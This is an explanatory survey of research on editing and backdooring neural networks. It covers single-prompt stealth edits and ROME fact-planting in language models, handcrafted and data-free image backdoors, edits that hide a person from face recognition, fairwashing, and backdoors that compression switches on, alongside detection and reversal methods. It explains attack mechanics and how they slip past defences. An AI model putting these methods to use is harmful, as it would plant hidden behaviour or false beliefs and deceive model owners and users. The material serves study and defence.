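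A good correction changes one reply and leaves the rest alone, which is also what an attacker wants from a backdoor. The guarantee that an edit will be this selective is stronger when n is high, so the paper's main conclusion is that a model that is easy to correct is also easy to attack. A low n removes the guarantee but doesn't rule out a successful attack.

### Trials on three models

The researchers tested GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba 1.4B. The first two are transformers. Mamba is a state space model, which has a different architecture but contains a block of nearly the same form. The prompts came from Multi-CounterFact, which has short factual statements to complete, and ZsRE, which has factual questions. At every fourth layer of each model, the researchers made 1,000 separate edits per collection, each correcting one answer that didn't match the expected one.

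In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same collection activated a detector. A further test used 1,000 edits and varied texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text:

| Model | Layer | Texts tested | Average rate of false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21 | 9,710 | 0 |
| GPT-J | 18 | 8,640 | 0 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 33 | 10,000 | 0.016% |

By the 3/n rule, the two zeros still allow true rates of up to about 0.03%.

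To look for wider effects, the researchers used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a text. They let the original model continue other prompts and measured how much an edit raised the perplexity of the resulting text. The average increase was 0.07% for Llama 3 8B and 0.08% for GPT-J. In later layers, most of the increase came from losing the overwritten neuron, which they confirmed by setting that neuron to zero without adding an edit.

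Edits worked best about halfway through a model, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. In early layers the intrinsic dimension was lower, so the bound gave weaker guarantees, and the wanted reply was harder to produce by optimisation. The problem was worst in Mamba's early layers, where the edit itself seemed to cause the extra perplexity.

The researchers also placed many edits in an extra block, which they call a jet-pack. With 10,000 edits at once, at least 99.8% of the corrections worked in each model, and no more than 0.08% of the remaining Multi-CounterFact prompts caused a false activation. But the extra block changes the architecture, as an added unit does.

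For the attacks, the researchers disguised the triggers. In each collection, they planted 500 triggers that had random typing errors in the prompt. They also planted two sets of 300 triggers per collection in which an odd sentence came before the prompt, either a random one from Wikipedia or a misspelt stock phrase. In one of the paper's examples, a customer service chatbot agrees to give away a car only if the request follows a sentence about a giant tortoise.

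Other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated a detector, and replies to other prompts changed little. The correctly spelt prompt never activated a detector, because the researchers discarded any trigger for which it would have. An owner who tests the obvious wording will therefore get a normal reply.

This precision also limits the attacker. The last token's feature vector depends on all the text before it, so an earlier conversation or a company's hidden instructions might move the vector out of the cap. The trials used bare prompts, so they didn't test this.

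### What a benchmark score can reveal

Developers usually check language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The stealth-edit researchers ran several benchmarks on five versions of GPT-J: the original, one with a neuron set to zero, and three with one edit each.

| Test | Original | Neuron set to zero | Each edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word on the Pile | 18.5724 | 18.5724 | 18.5724 |
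| tinyARC (science questions) | 48.90% | 48.44% | 48.44% |
| tinyGSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 3.01% | 3.01% | 3.01% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12.56% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The edited models scored the same as the model that had only lost a neuron, so the edits themselves had no measurable effect on the scores. But two of the tests could hardly have revealed any damage, because GPT-J solves almost none of the arithmetic problems and its MMLU-Pro score is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

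A benchmark can expose an edit that damages a model broadly, but it can't rule out a change to one reply, even in a stronger model. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by less than 0.01 percentage points, while the margin of error here was 0.3 points. Because the questions are public, an attacker can also check in advance that none of them activates the detector.

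### Edits to facts

An older family of methods changes what a model states as fact. The best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marie Curie", "discovered" and "radium", and replaces the object.

ROME works on a feed-forward matrix W, which turns an incoming vector k (the key) into an outgoing vector Wk (the value). The editor takes the key k* that the model computes at the last token of the subject, and finds a value v* that leads to the new object. In the notation of Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, the method then adds

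ΔW = r*k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where r* = v* − Wk*.

The matrix C summarises the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by k* gives r*, the change needed. Multiplying it by any other key k gives r* scaled by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). This factor is small for most keys, but it is zero only when k*ᵀC⁻¹k = 0.

ROME therefore has no equivalent of the detector's threshold, and an edit slightly changes the output for nearly every input. In the stealth-edit paper's comparison, a single ROME edit raised perplexity by 3.6% on Llama 3 8B and 6.8% on GPT-J, about 50 and 85 times the increase from a stealth edit. MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts by spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later variant, restricts the change to directions that leave the outputs for a chosen set of existing keys unchanged.

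The broader effect is partly intentional. Sun and colleagues found that the key at the end of a subject's name stays much the same in different sentences, so a factual edit can change the answer to many wordings of a question. This makes factual edits more useful for misleading ordinary users, who will never type a secret trigger, but it also gives the model's owner more chances to notice the edit.

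The damage varies greatly between models. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but that of Llama 3.2 3B only from 9.46 to 9.59. Repeated ROME edits could make a model collapse entirely. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced this to the original code, which used two kinds of key where the derivation requires one. The corrected version, r-ROME, makes far smaller changes to the weights.

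### Planting false and biased facts

These methods work just as well for false statements. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted claims such as "vaccines contain microchips" in five models. After being edited with ROME, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about everyday claims, up from 1%, and to 70% of reworded ones. Specialised claims with rare technical terms were harder to plant, with a success rate of 52%. Success rates for everyday claims ranged from 45% to 90% across the five models.

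Chen and colleagues also planted single stereotyped sentences, for example that the student who is bad at maths is female. One such sentence made a model give more biased answers to unrelated questions about gender, and even about race. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so an owner would need to test for bias to notice the change.

Newer results show a similar pattern. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *EditRisk-Bench* that ROME edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded 99% of the time and largely preserved general abilities, but the edited models kept only 42% of the answers that the edits should not have changed. An owner who compared old and new answers to such questions would be much more likely to notice an edit than one who checked only a general score.

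According to *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), even a few dozen edits can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. A safety test may therefore detect a large batch of edits even if it would miss a single one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that editing methods suit malicious users because they need little computing power, are widely available and are hard to notice, and because people share modified models without verification.

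### Recognising, tracing and reversing factual edits

Factual edits tend to make a model unusually confident, which defenders can look for as a sign of tampering. On GPT-2 XL, Holmov and colleagues found that the average probability of the answer was 0.87 for facts edited with ROME, compared with 0.045 for the original facts.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise edited facts from a model's internal features and output probabilities. Training needed only 63 edited and 63 unedited examples. The F1 score, which combines the share of edits found with the share of flagged facts that were actually edited, reached 98% for ROME on GPT-J. It ranged from 74% to 89% for MEMIT, and from 54% to 81% for MEND and MALMEN, which use a second network to compute the edit. A classifier trained on a base model also worked on fine-tuned versions of that model.

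The examiner has to know which method the attacker used and supply a list of facts to check. The tests also contained about as many edited facts as unedited ones, which makes the result look better than it is. In the best case, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. At that rate, someone checking 10,000 facts for a single edit would have to sort through about 140 false alarms.

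Working from the weights avoids the need for a list. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained the unedited part of a model to output the planted object when given an edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. For ROME edits, the trained model output the right object 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96% on Llama 3 8B and 91% on Qwen2.5 7B. For AlphaEdit edits, its accuracy was below 3%. The training examples came from edits to the untouched model, so a defender who has only the tampered version would have to produce them some other way.

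Youssef and colleagues reverse edits by a different route, which needs no training. Any matrix is a sum of simple rank-one matrices, which the singular value decomposition lists from largest to smallest. A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, and it is often large enough to dominate the first few terms. Dropping those terms removes most of the edit while keeping most of the original matrix. The best results, from 310 ROME edits per model, were:

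| Model | Terms dropped | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 63% | 26% |

The researchers chose the number of terms by checking against the original answers, which a real defender wouldn't have. Edits made with other methods were harder to undo. For single MEMIT edits, the best reversal rate was 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral 7B. Reversing AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B required dropping 2,162 terms and restored only 64% of the answers. The reversed Llama 3 8B models did about as well on general tests as the ROME-edited ones, but the paper's comparison doesn't include the original model.

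Holmov and colleagues show that the old answer can come back because ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without erasing it. The edited layer produces an exaggerated signal and later attention layers give it too much weight, so the original fact is still present but no longer reaches the output.

Researchers trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, usually no more than 10% of them. On edits not used in training, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases. When the mask was in place during editing, the success rate of the editing method ROME fell from 98% to 38%. The mask only partly repaired the model, lowering GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7, compared with 17.8 originally.

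A defender who has the weights from before and after the edit can learn much more. Sun and colleagues show that the difference between the two matrices can be used to work out how many facts changed and which space their keys span. Ranking candidate subjects by how closely their keys fit that space identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects, in batches of 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Using only the output scores from before and after identified 43% to 69% in batches of 100 on Llama 3 8B. Both approaches need a list of candidates that includes the edited subjects.

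Sun and colleagues see this mainly as a privacy risk, because developers also use edits to remove personal data. Their countermeasure blends the keys of unrelated subjects into the update as decoys. With 100 edits, a perfect search would give the true subjects an average rank of 50.5. The decoys raised the average rank for MEMIT from 51 to 394, and the edits still worked 96% of the time. A malicious editor could use the same method to hide which facts had changed, but the difference between the two matrices would still show that someone had edited the model.

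None of these defensive studies tested single-neuron stealth edits. The methods that rely on overconfident answers would find little evidence of a stealth edit, because it affects one prompt that the examiner is unlikely to try. Examining the weights looks more promising, since a detector with such a narrow cap needs a steep response, which may give its row unusually large weights.

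## Can an edit be aimed at a visible pattern, a person or a group?

The stealth edits described so far are triggered by a single image or prompt, which the attacker has to supply. Researchers have also edited networks to respond to a pattern that can be added to any image, and to every photograph of a chosen person. There is less evidence on edits against whole groups, because most research on hidden unfairness concerns retrained or substituted models. A wider target is more useful to an attacker, but it also includes more inputs that an owner might test.

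### A path from a pattern to a class

Early pattern backdoors came from poisoned training data. An attacker stamped a small patch on some training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so the network learned to associate the patch with that label. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker can get the same effect by changing a trained network's weights directly.

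Their method needs 50 to 250 sample images and does not change the network's architecture. They first set each neuron's output to zero, one at a time, to find neurons that the network can lose without becoming less accurate. From these they choose the neurons whose outputs differ most between images with and without the pattern, which make up 3% to 10% of each layer. They increase the weights leading into these neurons until the outputs for the two kinds of image overlap by less than 1%. Finally, they increase the weights that connect the neurons to the score of the attacker's class.

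Many image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches its weights, so the researchers overwrite one to three filters in the first layer with a copy of the pattern. They then work through the later layers, treating the change in each layer's output as the pattern for the next. For some networks they also adjust the pattern to make it easier to detect.

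Hong and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, using four architectures. The edited networks assigned the chosen class to at least 96% of images with the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images held steady in some networks and fell by up to three points in others, for instance from 97% to 94% on digits. An owner with a record of the original answers would notice a three-point fall, because it means at least 300 changed answers in 10,000. In this case, though, the attacker is the company that trained the model, or someone who reposted a public one, and the customer has no earlier version to compare with the 94% accurate digit classifier.

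The backdoors also survived the defences of the time. Neural Cleanse, an early form of trigger inversion (a search for input patterns that behave like a hidden trigger), flagged the digit models only 10% of the time when the pattern was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. A person would easily see a pattern of that size, which covers almost a fifth of the image. Fine-tuning, which means further training on clean images, left attack success rates of 88% to 100%. The attackers had set the biases so that the chosen neurons stayed near zero on clean images, so there was little for the training to correct.

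Fine-pruning removes filters that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network. Handcrafted backdoors still succeeded 81% to 96% of the time afterward, because the attackers had avoided using those filters. On small photographs, though, backdoors from poisoned data survived fine-pruning better than handcrafted ones.

### One neuron per layer

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to do without sample images altogether. Their edit takes over one neuron in each layer except the last. The neuron in the first layer acts as a switch. The attacker sets its weights to zero everywhere except at the pixels of the pattern, and makes each of those pixels as bright as possible if its weight is positive and as dark as possible otherwise. With xₙ for the brightness of pixel n, δₙ for its brightness in the pattern and wₙ for its weight, the switch outputs

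ReLU(λ − Σ|wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|),

where the sum covers only the pattern's pixels. An exact match gives λ, and the switch turns off once the weighted mismatch reaches λ. The researchers found that a λ of 0.1 was small enough in practice. Suppose the pattern has 16 pixels, all the weights have size 1, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. An average mismatch of 0.00625 per pixel, less than two grey levels out of 255, then turns the switch off.

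This extends the corner patch from the unit square to more dimensions. Every pixel in the pattern is at its minimum or maximum value, so the pattern sits at a corner of the cube of possible values. The switch responds only to a small region around that corner. In each later layer, one neuron takes its input only from the previous neuron on the path and multiplies it by a fixed factor. The last layer adds the amplified signal to the score of the attacker's class and subtracts it from the scores of all other classes.

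When an image does not activate the switch, the edited network gives exactly the same output as the original would with those few neurons removed. The edit therefore reduces accuracy on these images only as much as removing one neuron per layer would. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for small photographs. It fell by about 2.7 points for two ImageNet classifiers, probably because the attackers picked neurons at random instead of looking for dispensable ones. The attack success rate was 100% on all ten combinations of network and dataset, and the edit took less than a tenth of a second on a graphics processor.

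Cao and colleagues also prove that some tests can't work if no test image turns on the switch. Any test that uses only the network's outputs on those images, or how the outputs respond to tiny changes in the images, gives the same result as it would for the clean network with the neurons removed. Fine-tuning on such images gives no signal to change the neurons on the path. In experiments, they reported getting past six defences: Neural Cleanse, fine-tuning, fine-pruning, MNTD (a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models), I-BAU (which trains a model to resist misleading changes to its inputs) and Lipschitz pruning (which removes the channels that can amplify a small change the most).

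### The region that a pattern creates

A pattern that works in any image creates a different kind of decision region from a single trigger image. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, write an image x with the pattern t stamped on it as

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where the mask m is 1 at the pattern's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Stamping replaces some coordinates with fixed values and leaves the others alone. In three dimensions, if the pattern fixes only the height z, stamping moves every point straight up or down onto one horizontal plane, and the whole plane belongs to the attacker's class.

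Wang and colleagues prove that a backdoor creates exactly one such region if the pattern always works and no other pattern does. They call the region a hyperplane, but a hyperplane has just one dimension fewer than the space around it, so the term is exact only for a one-pixel pattern. A 16-pixel pattern in a 784-pixel image fixes 16 coordinates and leaves 768 free. A real region also has some thickness because near matches work too, as the data-free switch shows.

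The region is thin in the directions of the pattern's 16 pixels and extends across the whole input space in all other directions. Random testing misses it because few ordinary images have the right values at all 16 pixels. Trigger inversion has a chance of finding it because a defender can start from any photograph and enter the region by changing only those pixels, which isn't possible with a single-image edit.

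The theorem describes what any perfect pattern backdoor must look like, but the experiments concern backdoors learned in training. In those experiments, the pattern pushed the affected neurons onto one linear piece of their ReLU, which made the boundary flat. Wang and colleagues used this to design a training method that resets suspiciously linear neurons. The method cut attack success rates by a factor of about 55 on average, but it requires control over training, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. Networks trained on clean data can also learn patterns that act like triggers, so finding one doesn't prove tampering.

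*Model X-ray* (2024) tries to detect backdoored models from two-dimensional maps of their decision regions, drawn from clean images. A flat slice through the input space will usually miss a region defined by fixed values of 16 coordinates, so this method probably relies on wider distortions that training leaves around the backdoor. The data-free edit should leave few such distortions, since the edited network otherwise behaves like a clean one.

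### How the attacks fared later

The claim that the data-free backdoor can't be removed did not hold up well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, planted it in a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10 and applied nine defences. Four of them were among the six that Cao and colleagues had reported getting past:

| Defence | Accuracy afterwards | Attack success rate |
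|---|---|---|
| None | 88.99% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 86.85% | 0.03% |
| Lipschitz pruning | 88.96% | 9.57% |
| Fine-tuning | 86.68% | 10.10% |
| I-BAU | 85.48% | 100% |

Two other pruning methods also cut the success rate below 10%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attack's design helps explain why pruning works. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that never respond to clean images, and Lipschitz pruning is designed to detect a chain of neurons that multiplies its signal at every layer. The proof about fine-tuning covers only the training signal. Many training set-ups also shrink every weight a little at each step, even when there is no signal, which may be how fine-tuning weakened the path here.

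The edit may also have reduced accuracy more than in the original tests. The attacked network started at 89%, while ResNet18 networks with eleven other backdoors scored between 92.7% and 95.2%. Xu and colleagues did not test the handcrafted attack, which Hong and colleagues designed with pruning in mind. Grond, the attack Xu and colleagues developed, spreads a backdoor over many neurons and kept a success rate of at least 84% in every pruning test, but it works by retraining.

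A newer detector, described in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses only the last layer's weights and takes about a millisecond. It checks whether one class stands out from the others on up to 62 measures, such as average weight and bias. It found 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones. On a larger collection it found about the same share, but false alarms rose to 4.19%. All the backdoors in these tests came from training. The data-free edit changes the last layer too, by giving one neuron a positive weight for one class and negative weights for the rest, but the results don't show how often the detector would catch it.

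### Hiding one person or confusing two

A pattern backdoor works only if someone puts the pattern in the picture. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, removed this requirement with edits that make a face recognition system fail on ordinary photographs of a chosen person. The attacker needs only some photographs of that person.

Many face recognition systems have no fixed list of people. They turn each photograph into a feature vector (512 numbers in FaceNet) and declare a match if the angle between two vectors is below a threshold. The vectors for one person form a narrow cone, and the cones for different people point in nearly perpendicular directions.

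To hide a person, the attacker finds the average direction v of that person's vectors, scaled to length 1, and removes it from every vector x that the system produces:

x − ⟨x, v⟩v.

This removes what the person's photographs have in common and leaves only their differences, which point in all directions. Suppose each photograph's vector is 37 degrees from v and the leftover parts are unrelated. Two photographs of the person are then about 50 degrees apart before the edit and about 90 degrees after it, as if they showed different people. Other people's vectors are nearly perpendicular to v, so they barely change. For two random vectors in 512 dimensions, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them grows by about 0.2% on average.

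To confuse two people, the attacker removes the difference between their average directions, v₁ − v₂, which moves both averages to the point halfway between them. This also widens the cones, roughly doubling the squared distance between two photographs of the same person. The attacker compensates by stretching the latent space by a factor of about √2 along the merged direction.

Both operations are linear, and so is the last layer of the network. The attacker can therefore multiply the matrices and store the product in place of the old layer, with no training and no new units. Zehavi and colleagues tested FaceNet with two sets of weights on LFW, a standard collection of face pairs, and on SLLFW, a harder version in which the mismatched pairs look alike. Each row averages 100 attacks of each kind on randomly chosen people:

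| Training data and test | Original accuracy | Accuracy with one person hidden | Hiding succeeds | Accuracy with two people merged | Merging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

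In the first row, hiding a person led to three fewer correct answers in 10,000. The harder test leads to a stricter threshold for a match, which makes hiding easier and merging more difficult. An owner can therefore make impersonation harder by tightening the threshold, but this helps anyone who wants to avoid recognition.

The edits also worked on people whom the network should recognise easily. Hiding succeeded in 97.02% to 98.31% of comparisons for ten celebrities. Merging succeeded in 98.14% to 98.47% for four pairs of people who look very different from each other, including Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. When all ten celebrities were hidden in the same network, each edit still succeeded more than 96% of the time, and the network's accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

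These rates apply to single comparisons, but a system may compare a hidden person's new photograph with many stored ones. If it makes 20 comparisons, each with an independent 2.5% chance of a match, at least one will match about 40% of the time.

### Tests for a person-specific edit

Accuracy averaged over many people won't reveal the edit. But the trigger is an ordinary photograph, so an owner with two or more photographs of everyone in a database can test for the edit directly, by checking that each person still matches themselves. This would expose an edit that hides an employee or a suspect on a watch list. An edit that makes the system confuse two people is harder to find, because the impostor may not be in the database.

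The basic edit can also be detected from the weights. Removing a direction lowers the last layer's rank by one, where rank is the number of independent directions the layer's output can take. A trained layer normally has full rank, so Zehavi and colleagues propose checking the rank.

They then describe a variant that passes the rank check. In four popular face recognition systems, the last layer has at least 200 more inputs than outputs, so many directions in its input have no effect on its output. The attacker can restore full rank by connecting one of these unused directions, without bringing back any information about the hidden person. A changed last layer is not suspicious in itself, since developers often fine-tune only that layer before sharing a model.

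### A fault that disappears in the average

Suppose a model that decides on loan applications is wrong for 5% of applicants. An edit then raises the rate of wrong refusals by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of applicants. The overall error rate rises by 1% of 20 points, or 0.2 points, to 5.2%.

In a test with 10,000 random applicants, the expected number of errors rises from 500 to 520. Chance typically moves that number by about 22, so the owner has no reason to suspect anything. But about 100 of the applicants belong to the affected group, and their expected errors rise from 5 to 25. Chance typically moves that number by only about 2, so checking that group separately would make the fault obvious. An owner who had kept the original model's answers would also see about 20 changes, all in the same group.

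Checking larger groups isn't enough to detect the edit. A common measure of fairness, *disparate impact*, divides the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group by that of an advantaged one, and a widely used rule requires a ratio of at least 80%. Suppose the model originally accepts half of all men and half of all women, and everyone in the affected group is a woman. The group then makes up 2% of women, so women's acceptance rate falls only from 50% to 49.6%, and the ratio stays above 99%.

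Checking every possible subgroup can produce many false alarms. An auditor can define 59,049 groups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each of ten yes-or-no characteristics. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 3,000 groups will look suspicious even if the model is fair. To confirm a real fault, the auditor needs fresh data or a good reason to suspect a particular group.

The closest evidence from direct weight edits comes from Chen and colleagues, who planted a stereotyped sentence in language models and found that answers to unrelated questions became more biased. The face recognition edits, which Zehavi and colleagues tested only on individuals, don't extend easily to groups. Each hidden person uses up one direction of the latent space, and hiding ten people already lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. To hide a whole demographic group with one projection,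 an attacker would need a direction that the group's members share and other people don't.

### Passing a fairness audit

A company can also make an unfair system look fair to an auditor, which researchers call *fairwashing*. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) studies a company that gives auditors a special interface. The company can connect that interface to a fair model while its customers use an unfair one. It could create the fair model by retraining, or by adding a filter that adjusts the unfair model's answers.

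Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only this interface can't detect the switch. The company knows which fairness measure the auditor will calculate, so it can supply answers that pass. The auditor then calculates correct figures for the wrong model, and asking more questions doesn't help.

Their solution is to compare the interface with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the results that ordinary users see. The two sources needn't record the same details. In their experiment with census data, the auditor had to guess each person's gender from their name, and 94.2% of the guesses were right. If the company were honest, wrong guesses alone would cause about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. If it had changed 10% of the answers, the expected number would be about 19. The experiment reached a 70% chance of detection with 127 comparisons out of 750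 queries. The auditor must measure the error rate of the guesses independently, because a company that could influence that rate could pass off its own changes as wrong guesses.

Other methods change the evidence about a model rather than the model itself. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how a company could alter an audit dataset until it meets a disparate impact threshold, and examines statistical tests that can detect the changes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes earlier work on how a company can justify unfair decisions with reasons that look fair, or publish biased samples as proof of fairness. As a defence, it formalises how auditors can use what they already know, so that the company's data aren't their only standard of comparison.

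Comparing the answers an auditor receives with those the public receives can reveal an edit only if they come from different models. An edit against a small group can be made to the one model that everyone uses. The answers then match, and the auditor will find the fault only by testing that group.

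## Who could change a model, and at what point?

Every attack described so far needs someone who can change the model, and several people can do so between training and use. The stage at which they change it determines which checks can work. An edit can be exposed by comparing the model with a *trusted copy*, which is a version of the model, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, known to predate any tampering. A check at one stage can't detect a change made at a later one.

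| Stage | Who could make a change | What they could change | Check that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Employees, contractors | Data, code, parameters, architecture | Saved copies and records of the training run |
| Distribution | Anyone who re-uploads a model | The whole file | The developer's fingerprint |
| Fine-tuning | Suppliers of tuned weights or adapters | Base weights or added weights | Tests of the combined model |
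| Compression | Whoever prepared or compresses the model | Rounded, deleted or simplified weights | Tests of the compressed model |
| Compilation | Suppliers of the graph or compiler | The operations that the model performs | Comparison with the documented design, or a second compiler |
| Running | Other programs on the same machine | Weights in memory | Error correction and checks of the memory itself |

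### Insiders, repositories and adapters

An employee who can write to the finished weights could use any of the methods in the earlier sections. For instance, the face recognition edits of Zehavi and colleagues need only some photographs and a matrix multiplication. A contractor who trains the model has more freedom, and could plant a backdoor through the training data, code or random numbers.

The contractor's customer has no clean version to compare the model with, but a company that trains its own models can save copies during training and check that the released weights match the last one. This check would reveal an edit made after training, but not one made during it.

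IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls the supply chain a major vulnerability because developers rely on public data and third-party models that no single organisation can fully vet. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because buyers often cannot see how a model was originally trained.

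Outsiders can also tamper with a model during distribution. Anyone can download an open model, edit it and upload the result under a similar name, without access to the developer's systems. A user who has the developer's fingerprint of the original file can detect this if the two files are supposed to be identical. But people also share models that they have fine-tuned, converted or compressed. These are supposed to differ from the original, so a mismatch doesn't show that someone tampered with them.

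Some suppliers share only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour. LoRA, a common type, stores two thin matrices for each weight matrix it modifies and adds their product to that matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, while the smallest possible LoRA adapter for it has 8,192.

LoRA adapters can carry the edits to language models described earlier. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, which even the smallest LoRA adapter can represent. A stealth edit replaces one row of one matrix and one column of another, so two such adapters can represent it. The user's base model is unchanged, so it still passes any fingerprint check.

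Adapters can also carry backdoors learned in training. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, used LoRA to fine-tune a small Qwen language model on news articles, some of them poisoned. The model assigned the attacker's category to all 1,710 test articles that contained the trigger word. Its accuracy on ordinary articles was 94.9%, compared with 95.4% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. An owner who tests only the base model would miss the backdoor, because it exists only once the adapter is applied.

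### A backdoor that compression switches on

Developers often compress a model before deployment to save memory and computation. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits, pruning sets the smallest ones to zero, and low-rank approximation drops the smallest terms of a matrix's singular value decomposition. All three are meant to leave the model's outputs nearly unchanged. An attacker can prepare a model so that compression activates a backdoor, and the person who compresses it may know nothing about the attack.

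The preparation uses ordinary training with two goals. The full-precision model has to give correct answers even when the trigger is present, and the compressed version of the same model has to give the attacker's answer. Earlier researchers had done this with quantization and pruning. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, showed that it also works with low-rank approximation, and extended the pruning attack to a language model, Phi-2:

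| Model and task | Compression | Accuracy before and after | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Last layer cut from rank 10 to 8 | 93.7%, 93.3% | 10.0%, 98.4% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Last layer cut from rank 200 to 190 | 58.3%, 57.2% | 0.7%, 99.4% |
| Phi-2, answering questions | Several layers cut from rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 84.0%, 77.5% | 45.5%, 86.0% |
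| Phi-2, answering questions | 20% of weights pruned | 90.0%, 64.5% | 32.0%, 99.3% |

The backdoor was well hidden in the image classifiers. With ten classes, a 10% success rate for the trigger is about what you would expect from a model that ignores it. The backdoor was poorly hidden in Phi-2, where the trigger already worked in a third to almost half of cases before compression. Pruning also lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 25.5 points. An owner would probably notice either problem.

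Low-rank approximation of the last layer can make a model misclassify images that contain a trigger. The correct class's lead over its nearest rival is the sum of the contributions from each term in the decomposition of the layer's weights. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on a triggered image, with −3 from the large terms and +5 from the small ones. Compression drops the small terms, so the correct class now trails by 3. On ordinary images the small terms contribute little, so the model's answers stay the same.

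### How much compression is safe

Evans and Tanner also calculate the smallest weight change that can produce a given change in output. Suppose a layer receives the vector z, and its output has to shift by d to produce the new answer. For a single input, the smallest change to the layer's weight matrix is

ΔW = dzᵀ / ‖z‖²,

which has size ‖d‖/‖z‖. This is the ROME formula with the matrix C left out, so it makes the smallest possible edit but takes no account of other inputs. The derivation assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that the required shift d can be worked out backwards from the new output. In a five-layer test network, the formula gave minimum sizes of about 0.10 for the last two layers. Training found changes of 0.11 that flipped the answer, and changes of 0.09 that did not.

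Compression usually changes many layers at once, so they prove a second, looser result. Let γ be the lead of the right class, ‖Δθ‖ the overall size of the weight change, and L a limit on how fast the scores can move as the weights move. The answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

If compression keeps the right-hand side below γ, it cannot activate the backdoor for that input. Evans and Tanner applied this to one image and a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The right class started with a lead of 2.55:

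| Weights pruned | Right-hand side | Actual lead after pruning | Can the bound rule out a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | Yes |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | No |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | No |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | No |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | No, and the answer changed |

The bound is conservative. It stopped guaranteeing an unchanged answer at 11% pruning, but the answer didn't change until 17%. Across many images, the attack needed about 20% pruning for its success rate to exceed 70%.

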